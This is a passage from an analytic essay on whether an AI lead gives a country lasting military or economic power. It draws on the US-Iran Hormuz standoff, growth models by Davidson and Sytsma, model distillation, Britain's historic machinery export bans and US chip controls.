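Nothing since then has reversed that judgement. The United States and Iran agreed on a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June, which soon collapsed in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). By late June they were attacking each other again. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) described another truce in August that brought no lasting agreement.

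On 4 December, Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions in full. Iran has not published the list. According to *بزشكيان يريد «حلاً سلمياً»... و«الحرس» يلوح بتوسيع الهجمات* (2026), a report in the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, officials' statements suggest that Iran is demanding an end to sanctions and the American naval blockade, the release of frozen Iranian money, compensation, and guarantees against new attacks.

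Sources disagree about how closed the strait is. The White House says the shipping lanes are open and oil exports from the Gulf have recovered. The US Navy escorts some tankers. But the shipping analysts Kpler counted at least 19 vessels attacked in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Oil still costs over 30 percent more than before the war. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart cites an estimate that traffic in mid-November was about 65 percent below its pre-war level.

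The United States is also putting pressure on Iran through a blockade, which has turned back 163 commercial vessels and, by the American military's count in November, had stopped Iran from exporting more than $30 billion worth of crude oil. President Trump argues that this pressure is enough and that he does not need a deal. He may be right if Iran's economy collapses. But after nine months, each side can stop much of the other's shipping, and neither has given in. America's huge advantage in the air has not changed that, because a few mines, missiles or drones can scare off a tanker's owner or insurer.

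### Cheap weapons with AI in them

Iran's drones fit a wider argument that AI will help weaker states more than one would expect from such an advanced technology. The United States leads in large models, which need data centres full of advanced chips, but a drone can recognise a vehicle and steer into it without such hardware.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine uses small AI models at scale on cheap processors. The models are roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, and each processor has about a fourteenth of the power of a high-end AI chip. It also describes a Chinese dataset for teaching software to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. A seven-month lead in frontier models would be of little use against either system.

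A state that would lose every air battle can still make a war expensive, because the economics can favour the weaker side even when most of its weapons miss. Suppose, using invented figures, that a drone costs $50,000 and the missile that shoots it down costs $1 million. Launching 4,400 drones would cost $220 million, and firing one missile at each would cost $4.4 billion, 20 times as much. If one drone in ten gets through, each hit costs the attacker $500,000. If AI guidance that resists jamming raises the share to four in ten, the cost per hit falls to $125,000.

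The advantage may not last. If the defender can shoot down the same drone with a $25,000 interceptor, it spends half as much as the attacker. AI should help with interception too, since a cheap interceptor needs good software to hit a small target. The stronger state can also buy its own attack drones. But Foreign Affairs argues that the United States will not have the kind of lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth aircraft and guided bombs.

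Cheap weapons have so far been better at denying an enemy the use of something than at taking it from them. Iran can make the strait dangerous, but it has not broken the American blockade. Its 6,600 missiles and drones also did not give it a favourable ratio of enemy deaths to its own, at least against American forces.

### Which aims a military lead can secure

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between taking something by force and making an opponent hand it over. A large military lead is more reliable for taking something by force. The stronger side doesn't need the loser's agreement to destroy an army in open country, sink a fleet or expel an invader, as the coalition did in Kuwait.

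Making an opponent give something up also depends on the opponent's choices. In the simplest model, a government gives in when the further damage it expects is worse than what it would lose by complying. A technological lead increases the damage the stronger side can threaten, but it doesn't reduce what the opponent would lose by complying. Serbia gave up control of Kosovo after months of bombing in 1999, and its government survived the concession. Iran's leaders may see the demands they face as a threat to their rule, which would give them reason to endure much more. The stronger side's patience matters too, especially when it is fighting far away and the opponent is fighting at home.

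Superior weapons help least when the aim is to govern another country. An occupier needs people to obey when no soldier is watching, and that takes local allies, acceptable rulers and often decades of effort. AI surveillance and robot police might one day replace some of those allies, though no occupier has yet shown that they can. If they did, the record since 1945 would be a poor guide to future occupations.

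For the United States and China, an AI lead would therefore be most useful in a limited fight over something one side can physically take or protect. Superior drones, sensors and cyberweapons might let the United States sink an invasion fleet on its way to Taiwan, or let China keep American ships away from the island, unless nuclear weapons stopped the fight first. The same lead would be much less likely to let either country choose the other's government. Even the limited fight could be hard, because China and Russia studied the Gulf War and built air defences and long-range missiles to prevent a repeat. Malkasian writes that American planners now generally regard the 1991 approach as obsolete against such opponents.

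## Whether the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country leading in AI might also gain power without fighting, if its economy grew until it dwarfed all the others. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in August 2025 that the United States or China likely could do this, but only with a determined effort to stop other countries from copying its technology. He calls his conclusions tentative and does not address whether rivals would attack the leader before then.

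### Growth that speeds up with size

Countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep their relative size. If one economy produces twice as much as another and both grow by 3 percent a year, the first will still produce twice as much a century later.

Davidson thinks this would change once AGI arrived and robots could do physical work. A country could then spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more labour. He illustrates the result with the formula

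Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's size at the start, t is the number of years and k is a constant. In this formula an economy of size Y grows at a rate of kY a year, so a larger economy grows faster. The table shows economies of 2 and 1 with k = 0.01 per year.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
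| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 67% |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2% | 98% |

Under this formula, the larger economy becomes infinite in year 50, so the formula can describe real growth only until that growth reaches some physical limit. The smaller economy has a size of 2 that year. It is always 50 years behind, even though the gap in size grows without bound.

Davidson also gives a finite example. An economy 50 percent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead if both grow by 3 percent a year. If both follow the same path and growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, the 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

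Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, explain why standard growth models can produce this kind of acceleration. They write output as Y = AK^β, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital, which would include AI workers and robots. Growth speeds up with size if

λ/φ + β > 1

where λ/φ measures how strongly extra research raises the level of technology in the long run. An estimate for the American economy puts it at 0.32, so β has to be above 0.68. If twice as many machines and AI workers produce twice as much, β is 1 and the condition holds easily. If shortages of land or energy pushed β down to 0.6, it would fail.

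Erdil and Besiroglu's second model shows that fast growth alone is not enough for Davidson's argument. In it, technology does not improve and the economy grows by building more AI workers. They estimate from chip prices and a guess at the brain's computing power that each worker might cost about $15,000. An economy that invested a fifth of its output would then grow by about 30 percent a year. But a second country with the same AI and the same investment rate would grow just as fast, whatever its size.

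The leader would gain only by starting earlier. If it grew by 30 percent a year while the follower still grew by 3 percent, a head start of seven months would raise its relative size by about 15 percent, and a head start of three years would double it. Growth in this model is roughly proportional to the share of output a country invests, so a follower that invested more could eventually overtake the leader. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China has saved much more than a fifth of its output.

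### Why the leader would need half of world output

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. If growth depends on the size of the whole trading area, a group of small economies can grow as fast as one large economy. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it cut itself off, the countries that produce the other 75 percent could keep trading with each other and outgrow it.

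He accepts this objection and concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. He also doubts that the United States could bargain for a larger share than its current 25 percent, because stopping trade would hurt it more in the long run than it would hurt the others.

A bloc of countries might already be large enough to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson puts the European Union at about 15 percent of world output, Japan at 4, Britain at 3, Canada at 2 and Australia at 1.5. Together with the United States, they produce 50.5 percent, a narrow majority that the bloc would lose if Canada alone stayed out.

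### Britain's rise as a precedent

Davidson thinks the United States might also pass 50 percent by itself if it repeated Britain's eightfold rise in its share of world output. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now 1 to 3. Multiplying that ratio by eight would make it 8 to 3, giving the United States 8/11 of world output, or a little over 70 percent. China's ratio is 1 to 4, so the same increase would make it 8 to 4, or two-thirds of world output.

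The eightfold figure covers a much longer period than the Industrial Revolution. It compares a share of 1 percent in 1500 with 8 percent in 1900, and more than half of those four centuries came before the first factories. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain had about 3 percent of world output in 1700 and 9 percent in 1870. A threefold increase relative to the rest of the world would raise US output from one third of the other countries' combined output to an equal amount, which is exactly half of the world total.

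The early figures are also very uncertain. Broadberry says in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that Maddison's data from before 1870 contain a large amount of "guesstimation". Maddison's figures are also adjusted for price differences between countries, while the 25 percent figure is not. With that adjustment, the United States has only about 15 percent of world output today, and an eightfold increase in its output would raise its share to 59 percent.

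Population growth explains much of Britain's rise. Britain's share of the world's people nearly tripled, from about 0.9 percent in 1500 to 2.5 percent in 1913, and its output per person also roughly tripled relative to the world average. Britain's record therefore does not show that better technology alone can raise a country's share of world output eightfold. But AI workers could take the place of population growth and multiply far faster than people, so the comparison may even understate what AI could do.

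Industrialisation is a much better precedent for a group of early adopters outgrowing everyone else than for a single leader doing so. Britain at its peak produced less than a tenth of world output, because other countries industrialised too. Maddison's tables, as reported by Silicon Canals, put Western Europe's share at 23.6 percent in 1820 and 33.5 percent in 1913. Over the same period, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States increased their combined share more than elevenfold, from 1.9 to 21.7 percent. Together the two groups went from about a quarter of world output to 55 percent, while Asia excluding Japan fell from 56 percent to 22 percent.

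### Foreign suppliers

No country can make everything it needs to grow. Making advanced chips, for example, requires machines from the Dutch company ASML. If the United States cut off all trade, it would have to learn to build those machines itself before it could make more chips.

Davidson thinks a leader could withstand the loss of trade. In his example, every country's output falls to a third when trade stops, so a leader that produced more than half of the world's output still does. If economies are doubling every year or faster, the leader soon makes up the loss. A credible threat to stop trading might be enough to win it a deal that preserved its advantage. He considers it especially plausible that the leader would separate gradually, growing a little more slowly while it builds its own suppliers.

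This reply assumes that every country loses the same share of its output. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output. If its output falls to a third of its previous level while everyone else's falls to half, each side is left with 20 percent of the original total and the leader has lost its majority. The leader might well lose a larger share than the others, because its most advanced industries would probably have the longest supply chains.

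### Copying by followers

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries can copy the leader's technology. The leader has to discover each new technology, while followers can buy the product, take it apart and learn from it. He points to the rapid growth of Japan and China in the twentieth century, and to DeepSeek's R1 model, which built on American training methods.

American companies would also have strong reasons to spread the technology themselves. AI that can do intellectual work is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual labor, most of which are outside the United States. In one of Davidson's examples, American AI systems tell German workers how to use existing German machines to build advanced robots, which then build the next generation in Germany. If several American AI companies compete for the contract, the German firms may keep most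 of the profit.

Each such sale makes the American seller richer but can reduce the American share of future world output, because the buyer's country learns something from it. To prevent this, the government would have to block many profitable deals or charge foreign buyers for what their countries would learn. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies. He thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their existing controls on chip exports. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try to outgrow other countries.

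Copying could still come too late. If American technology advanced at 100 times the normal speed, a foreign company with only human engineers might need a year to reproduce a product. By then the product would be as outdated as a century-old one is today. The delay would be shorter if the company could buy or build AI nearly as capable as America's, since that would speed up copying as well as invention.

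How long the leader must stay ahead to outgrow the rest of the world depends on how fast it can build physical things. Davidson estimates that soon after AGI, the stock of machines and other physical capital would double in about a year. If the whole American economy doubled every year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent a year, the United States would need about 20 months to go from 25 percent of world output to half. A head start of seven months, roughly its present lead in AI models, would raise its share only to a third. If its output doubled every month, seven months would raise its share to about 98 percent.

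Davidson uses a similar calculation to ask whether a single company could outgrow the world. A company with $1 trillion of machines would need nine doublings to exceed the $400 trillion of physical capital elsewhere. That would take nine months if the machines doubled every month and nine years if they doubled every year. He calls this unlikely but plausible, and he became somewhat more open to it after concluding that the company would probably have AI well beyond the first AGI by then.

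### The precedent for allies

Outgrowing the rest of the world could also set a precedent that threatens the winners. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 do the same to their 25 partners. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

His two best replies are that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its own citizens from splitting off. The second reply does not apply to an alliance. The United States produces 25 of the allied bloc's 50.5 percent, or just under half, so even a small gain from AI would let it outgrow its partners next. European and Japanese governments would have good reason to demand access to the technology before agreeing to exclude others, and the more access they received, the harder it would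 be to prevent copying.

### Resources in space

Davidson's other argument is about resources that nobody controls yet, especially those in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect most of the rest would have far more energy than all the others.

A country with 60 percent of world output might collect only 60 percent of this energy, which would leave its share unchanged. It would gain more if the first to arrive could keep others out, but Davidson leaves open whether that is possible. Space could also make a temporary lead permanent. Without space resources, followers would eventually catch up when the leader reached the limits of technology. But if the leader had already taken 90 percent of the solar system's resources, followers would stay behind even with the same technology.

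### Simulating a lead that feeds itself

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, uses simulations to ask when a temporary lead in AGI would turn into lasting economic dominance. The model follows a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or a bloc. Setting aside the head start and any shortage of hardware, two equations form its core:

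dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

Here x is the gap in quality between the two sides' AI, and z is the gap in how widely they use it. Both gaps are logarithms of ratios, so zero means the two sides are equal. A negative λ means that a gap tends to close, for instance through copying. The number β measures how much wider use improves AI, and ρ measures how much better AI widens its use.

Suppose copying and imitation alone would close each gap by 20 percent a year, so that both λs are −0.2. If β and ρ are both 0.1, equal gaps shrink by 10 percent a year. If they are both 0.3, the gaps grow by 10 percent a year even though the follower keeps copying the technology. In general, when both λs are negative, the lead grows if βρ exceeds λₓλ_z.

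Sytsma ran 4,000 combinations of assumptions, with head starts of three, six, 12 and 24 months, and tested whether the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Starting from equal incomes, the leader's growth rate would have to exceed the follower's by about 26 percentage points a year. The leader reached the threshold in 39 to 62 percent of the runs, depending on the head start and how quickly investment responded. The median times in the table come from *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter article on the results with the same title.

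| Feedback | How the lead grows | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Better AI speeds up AI research | 1,942 | About 10 years |
| Hardware moat | Income from AI pays for more computing power, which allows wider use and better AI | 80 | About 14.5 years for this and the flywheel together |
| Development flywheel | Wider use produces data that improves AI, which leads to wider use | 2 | See above |

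Lengthening the head start from three months to 24 raised the share of runs that reached the threshold by only 16 to 20 percentage points. About a fifth of all runs returned towards equality. In more than a quarter, the gap kept growing but stayed below the threshold, and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

The main result depends heavily on one assumption, although the article concludes that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions". Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50. A positive value means that a lead in AI quality widens by itself, so about five-eighths of the runs began with an intelligence explosion built in. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without one, only 82 (between 5 and 6 percent) reached the threshold.

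The top of that range is partly a guess. It starts from an estimate that automated research would make AI software progress four times as fast. Sytsma then assumes that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up as an advantage after copying by the follower. If the leader kept only a tenth, the top of the range would be about 0.2, and roughly 40 percent of the runs, instead of 62.5 percent, would begin with an intelligence explosion. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about how likely a lasting lead is, though they are good evidence about which feedbacks could make a lead last.

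### When the follower responds late

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own. "Full-stack denial" means restricting the leader's access to chips and slowing its research and data-centre construction. "Ecosystem containment" means limiting how widely other markets adopt the leader's AI. The table covers only runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap.

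| Response at a fivefold gap | Success with an intelligence explosion | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| Medium full-stack denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

Starting denial earlier helps, but strong denial still prevents only about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps caused by an intelligence explosion. When denial fails after a fivefold gap, it delays the hundredfold gap by a little over a year on average.

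The simulated responses fail partly because they are mild. Strong denial lowers λₓ by only 0.06, which is too little to stop a feedback of 0.3 or 0.5. A government that feared permanent inferiority might try much more drastic measures, including sabotage. On the other hand, the model assumes that a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose these restrictions at all.

The simulations also leave out third countries, alliances and most trade. This is a serious limit because, according to Davidson, the leader's prospects depend on whether the other countries keep trading with each other. The strength of the feedbacks stays constant for 20 years, although research usually gets harder as technology advances. Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace all human labour and works reliably.

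The result concerns income, not power. Sytsma writes that a decisive economic advantage would not by itself let a country force others to obey.

### Whether growth will accelerate at all

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. One common reason is the Baumol effect, in which the tasks that are hardest to improve hold back the whole economy. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which this effect can limit growth even when automation is nearly complete.

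Suppose the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and AI takes over 90 percent of them at almost no cost. All workers move into the remaining 10 percent, which still need people. With ten times as many people doing those tasks, output rises tenfold. Spread over 20 years, that is growth of about 12 percent a year, which is extraordinary but well below the 30 percent that economists often call explosive. Growth then slows unless AI takes over more of the remaining tasks.

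Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people who predict bottlenecks seldom calculate how much growth could happen before the bottleneck limits it. They estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century, and warn against high confidence in that number. They also report Davidson's 2021 estimate of a 30 percent chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

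They think regulation could prevent explosive growth, although this would probably take lasting global cooperation. Uneven regulation might matter more for relative power. If the United States restricted AI and robots while China did not, China could outgrow it even with slightly worse models. A shortage of minerals or energy would also change who benefits, since the countries that owned them could charge the AI leader more.

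So far AI has not produced growth close to this. CADE Project's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence* summarises a January 2026 study by White House economists, which found short-term job losses in some occupations exposed to AI but stable unemployment overall. If AI were already replacing most labour, one would expect unemployment to rise. The study also found that middle-income countries account for a large share of the world's AI use despite investing little in it at home, so AI use is spreading well beyond the countries that build it.

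Investment was also well below what the more dramatic simulations assume. Sytsma cites $102.6 billion in worldwide spending on cloud computing infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. At an annual rate, that was about 0.4 percent of world output, near the bottom of the simulated range of 0.3 to 10 percent.

This evidence counts against the idea that a lead in today's models is already letting one country outgrow the others. It has much less bearing on what would happen after AGI, because Davidson's argument requires machines that can do physical as well as intellectual work and earn enough to pay for building more of themselves.

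## How technological gaps close, and attempts to keep them open

A follower can skip some of the leader's work by reading its research, hiring its engineers, taking its products apart or stealing its designs. Governments have often tried to stop this. Britain restricted exports of machinery for almost 150 years, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

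### How followers learn

Published research is the easiest source of knowledge for those trying to catch up. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and anyone could build on it. Rivals can also learn from partial disclosures. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it kept the training method secret but showed a graph in which the model's answers improved as it spent more computing power on each question. Rivals could see from the graph that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

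Experienced workers who change employers bring knowledge that nobody has written down. Liang Mong-song, a former senior researcher at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, became joint head of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in 2017. Within six years SMIC was making chips for Huawei that few outsiders had expected it could make with its older machines, though Liang was only one of many reasons.

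A follower can also copy a product. In 1944 several American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East after missions against Japan. Soviet engineers took one apart, and their copy flew in 1947.

Espionage can save a country years of work, but the country still has to build the technology itself. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, yet as Kokotajlo points out, it still needed four more years to make its first bomb. Similar theft happens in AI. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China.

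Secrecy cannot prevent independent invention. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed jet engines separately in the 1930s. A follower who knows that something is possible also has an easier task than the first inventor, who might have been attempting something impossible.

### Open-weight models and distillation

An open-weight model removes most of the work of copying because the developer publishes the trained parameters. In 2024, researchers linked to China's army reported that they had adapted Meta's Llama model for military intelligence work. American companies can learn from Chinese open-weight models in the same way.

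Closed models leak through their answers. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of prompts, records its answers and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. In the simplest version, the developer adjusts the weaker model's parameters, θ, to maximise

Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the stronger model's answer and p_θ is the probability that the weaker model would give that answer. The developer does not need to know how the stronger model works.

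For its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model. It trained one by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and learns from its successes, and the other on examples produced mainly with R1. The first copy solved 47 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition and the second solved 72.6 percent. For a model of that size, learning from a stronger model worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

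American companies say Chinese developers have distilled their models without permission. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, far fewer than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek had used to distil R1 into smaller models.

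These accusations come from competitors, and they don't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result. Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking, since the follower learns mostly what the stronger model can already do. A leader can block distillation by keeping its best model private, but it gives up the income from selling access.

### Britain's bans

Parliament banned the export of stocking-making machines in 1696. In 1719 it outlawed attempts to recruit skilled workers for foreign countries, and it later extended the export ban to machinery for cotton, iron and other industries. According to a notice in The Gazette, the official newspaper, the penalties covered parts, models and plans as well as whole machines. Anyone who brought a successful case could keep half the fine.

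Foreign governments recruited British workers despite the act of 1719. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes John Holker, who came from near Manchester and worked for the French government for decades. He collected technical details, tools and samples, and persuaded English workmen to move to France. About 1,000 British artisans went there during the eighteenth century. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, by the historian J. R. Harris, describes how France continued to acquire workers and machines after the act.

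British skills and tools also reached the United States. Samuel Slater, who had managed work in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 and built spinning machines there from memory. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy 1977) quotes a letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who took his cutlery tools to Boston. When customs officers there asked whether he had sworn a false oath to leave England, he replied with a line of satirical verse blaming whoever demanded the oath. They laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

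Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting many machines. This made little sense, since a mechanic could legally go abroad and build a machine he could not legally export. By 1841, manufacturers could export steam engines freely and, with a licence, machines that prepared cotton for spinning, but not machines for the later stages. Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, from the record of parliamentary debates, includes several examples of exporters defying the ban. One shipped 500 cutters for finishing woollen cloth by declaring them as "Chaff Cutters", a farm tool. Another, refused a licence, told the official that his machine would leave the country within 24 hours anyway.

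Smugglers charged 40 to 50 percent of a machine's value if it was bulky, 10 to 25 percent if it was small, and an average of 25 percent for all the machinery in a cotton mill. These figures come from machine-makers who wanted the export ban lifted, but customs officials also told Parliament that the ban was unenforceable. According to Hansard, officers usually seized only parts of machines, which were worthless on their own, so the owners could buy them back for a nominal sum and export them.

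William Gladstone, the future prime minister, was in charge of trade policy in 1843 and calculated how little the remaining ban achieved. Foreign-made machines cost 20 to 30 percent more than British ones, but transport and import duties would use up most of that difference. Foreign manufacturers would therefore save only 5 to 10 percent on their machines if they could buy British. Machinery accounted for at most 5 percent of the value of the goods, so the ban raised their costs by

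0.05 × 0.05 to 0.05 × 0.10

or 0.25 to 0.5 percent.

The ban also encouraged competitors. Belgian exports of machinery rose from £69,000 in 1834 to an average of £146,000 over the five years before the debate. Gladstone described an Italian buyer who had wanted British machines but had just ordered from Belgium. After Britain relaxed the rules for cotton machinery, makers in Zurich stopped producing it because they could not compete with Lancashire. According to Hansard, a speaker in the House of Lords called the ban "practically, a nullity", and Parliament repealed it in the year of the debate.

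Gladstone was arguing for repeal, and his calculation applies only to the last years of the policy. He acknowledged that before foreigners built their own machines, they had paid about 50 percent more than British manufacturers. The bans may well have delayed foreign manufacturers in the eighteenth century. The length of the delay is hard to estimate because war with France also disrupted trade and travel for most of the years between 1793 and 1815.

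Britain's lead lasted for decades after its machines had spread. In 1860 Britain still had 40 to 45 percent of the world's modern industrial capacity, because countries trying to catch up needed trained workers, coal, railways and customers as well as designs.

### American controls on AI chips

The United States is trying to control chipmaking equipment, which is much harder to copy than a spinning machine. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article, notes that this equipment contains thousands of parts, many of them advanced products from other countries. The American government can also punish foreign companies that break its rules, whereas British smugglers could insure their cargo against discovery.

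The main US export test for chips multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. Since October 2023, exporting chips that score 4,800 or more to China has generally required a licence. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, for China. Other limits cover memory, chip density and the machines that make chips.

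Washington has both tightened and loosened the rules.

| Date | Main change for China |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for the most advanced AI chips and for many chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | Rules extended to the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version |
| April 2025 | Licences required for the H20 too |
| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, with 15 percent of the revenue promised to the US government |
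| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200, which has the same score as the H100 and more memory |

The January 2026 change left Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell chips off limits. By November the United States was also making it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips.

Many AI chips have reached China despite export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into the country in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Huawei also got TSMC to make more than two million processor dies for its AI chips by ordering through another company.

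Even so, the controls have probably slowed China's computing power much more than its models. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. The large American lead in computing power is consistent with this, though American companies would probably have spent more on chips than Chinese companies even without the controls.

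Critics say the controls have helped Chinese competitors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had lost his company much of the Chinese market and encouraged China to develop its own chips. He has an obvious commercial interest, but export controls helped Belgian machine-makers in the same way. But China was already trying to replace foreign chips before 2022, so it is unclear how much extra effort the controls caused.

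The small gap between American and Chinese models is weak evidence that the export controls have failed, because nobody knows how large the gap would be without them. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the US government extended the controls to cover them.

Gladstone's calculation gives one reason to expect a leaky chip ban to hurt more than Britain's leaky machinery ban did. Suppose smuggling adds 25 percent to the price of equipment. If equipment is 5 percent of a product's cost, that cost rises by about 1 percent. If it is half the cost, as chips might be for an AI service, the cost rises by 12.5 percent. A chip shortage also limits how many AI systems a country can run, whatever it pays, so the controls could matter more as AI does more of the work in the economy.

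### Ding's theory of diffusion

Restricting exports makes the most sense if power goes to the country that is first with a technology. Many scholars have held a version of this view, called leading-sector theory, in which a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries and earning monopoly profits from them. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that power shifts instead to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses the 2024 book in which he makes this case and includes his reply.

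The diffusion of a technology across many industries could matter more than a large gain in one, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If an industry that produces 5 percent of a country's output doubles its productivity, total output rises by about 5 percent. If a general-purpose technology raises productivity by only 10 percent, but in industries that produce 80 percent of output, total output rises by 8 percent.

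Ding thinks the main requirement is many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to different industries, and that a few brilliant inventors are not enough. He supports the theory with three historical cases and a statistical comparison of how countries adopted computers.

| Industrial revolution | Strength in leading sectors | What spread widely | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Britain, in textiles and steam engines | Mechanisation and the factory system | Britain |
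| Second | Germany, in chemicals | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | The United States, which overtook Britain |
| Third | Japan, in consumer electronics | Computers | The United States, which kept its lead |

Britain's rise does little to decide between the theories, because Britain was ahead in both respects. Ding stresses institutions such as mechanics' institutes, which taught engineering in evening lectures. Germany and Japan support his theory better. German chemists made celebrated discoveries, but the United States gained more by using machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries. Japan led in important electronics industries in the 1980s, but American companies adopted computers more widely, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

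Applied to AI, the theory favours the United States. China does well on research spending, scientific papers and patents, but Ding argues that it trails in software engineering skills and in how widely companies adopt digital technology. He thinks American policymakers worry too much about secrets reaching China, and that turning away Chinese students who would become AI engineers in America is self-destructive.

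Reviewers in the Drezner and colleagues roundtable accept that diffusion matters but question what Ding's theory can predict. Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can reliably foresee which technologies will become general-purpose, and that their benefits take decades to arrive, which is too long for most politicians. He also says the book ignores the political fights over who wins and loses. Ding answers that researchers can look for likely candidates by counting how many fields mention a technology in their patents. He cites American programmes for training technical workers as a long-term investment that politicians did make, and says his job was to explain how power shifts, even if leaders find the answer hard to use.

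Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify which institutions are good at spreading technology before he looks at which countries succeeded. Otherwise, he risks calling a country's institutions good because technology spread there. Ding concedes that he does not specify them and that their form has changed from one revolution to the next, but says their function of widening engineering knowledge has stayed the same. The historian Victor Seow asks how governments would know whether a technology has really spread, since systems that look impressive from a distance often work unevenly.

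David Kang argues that Japan never had much chance of overtaking the United States because its population was too small. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it needs only a quarter of American output per person to match total American output. Ding replies that power depends on economic efficiency as well as size. By his figures, Japan reached about 85 percent of American output per person and 71 percent of total American output in the 1990s. China's total output is now about 65 percent of the American total.

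Ding is right that China is less efficient, but this doesn't fully answer Kang. China has four times the population of the United States and 65 percent of its output, so it produces about 16 percent as much per person. If power is measured as total output multiplied by output per person, China scores only about a tenth of the American figure, and Japan at its peak scored several times higher than China. Adjusting for China's lower prices would raise its score considerably. The measure also rates Japan in the 1990s as a much stronger rival than China is today, which is odd because Japan had no nuclear weapons and only modest armed forces.

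Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might replace workers and drive its own diffusion, which is the most important doubt about applying the theory to advanced AI. Earlier technologies spread slowly partly because people had to learn how to use them. If AI systems could do the engineers' work, a country might need far fewer trained people, and the decades-long delay could shrink. Ding's cases are therefore a better guide to AI that helps workers than to AI that replaces them.

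### Why armies struggle to copy or even use new weapons

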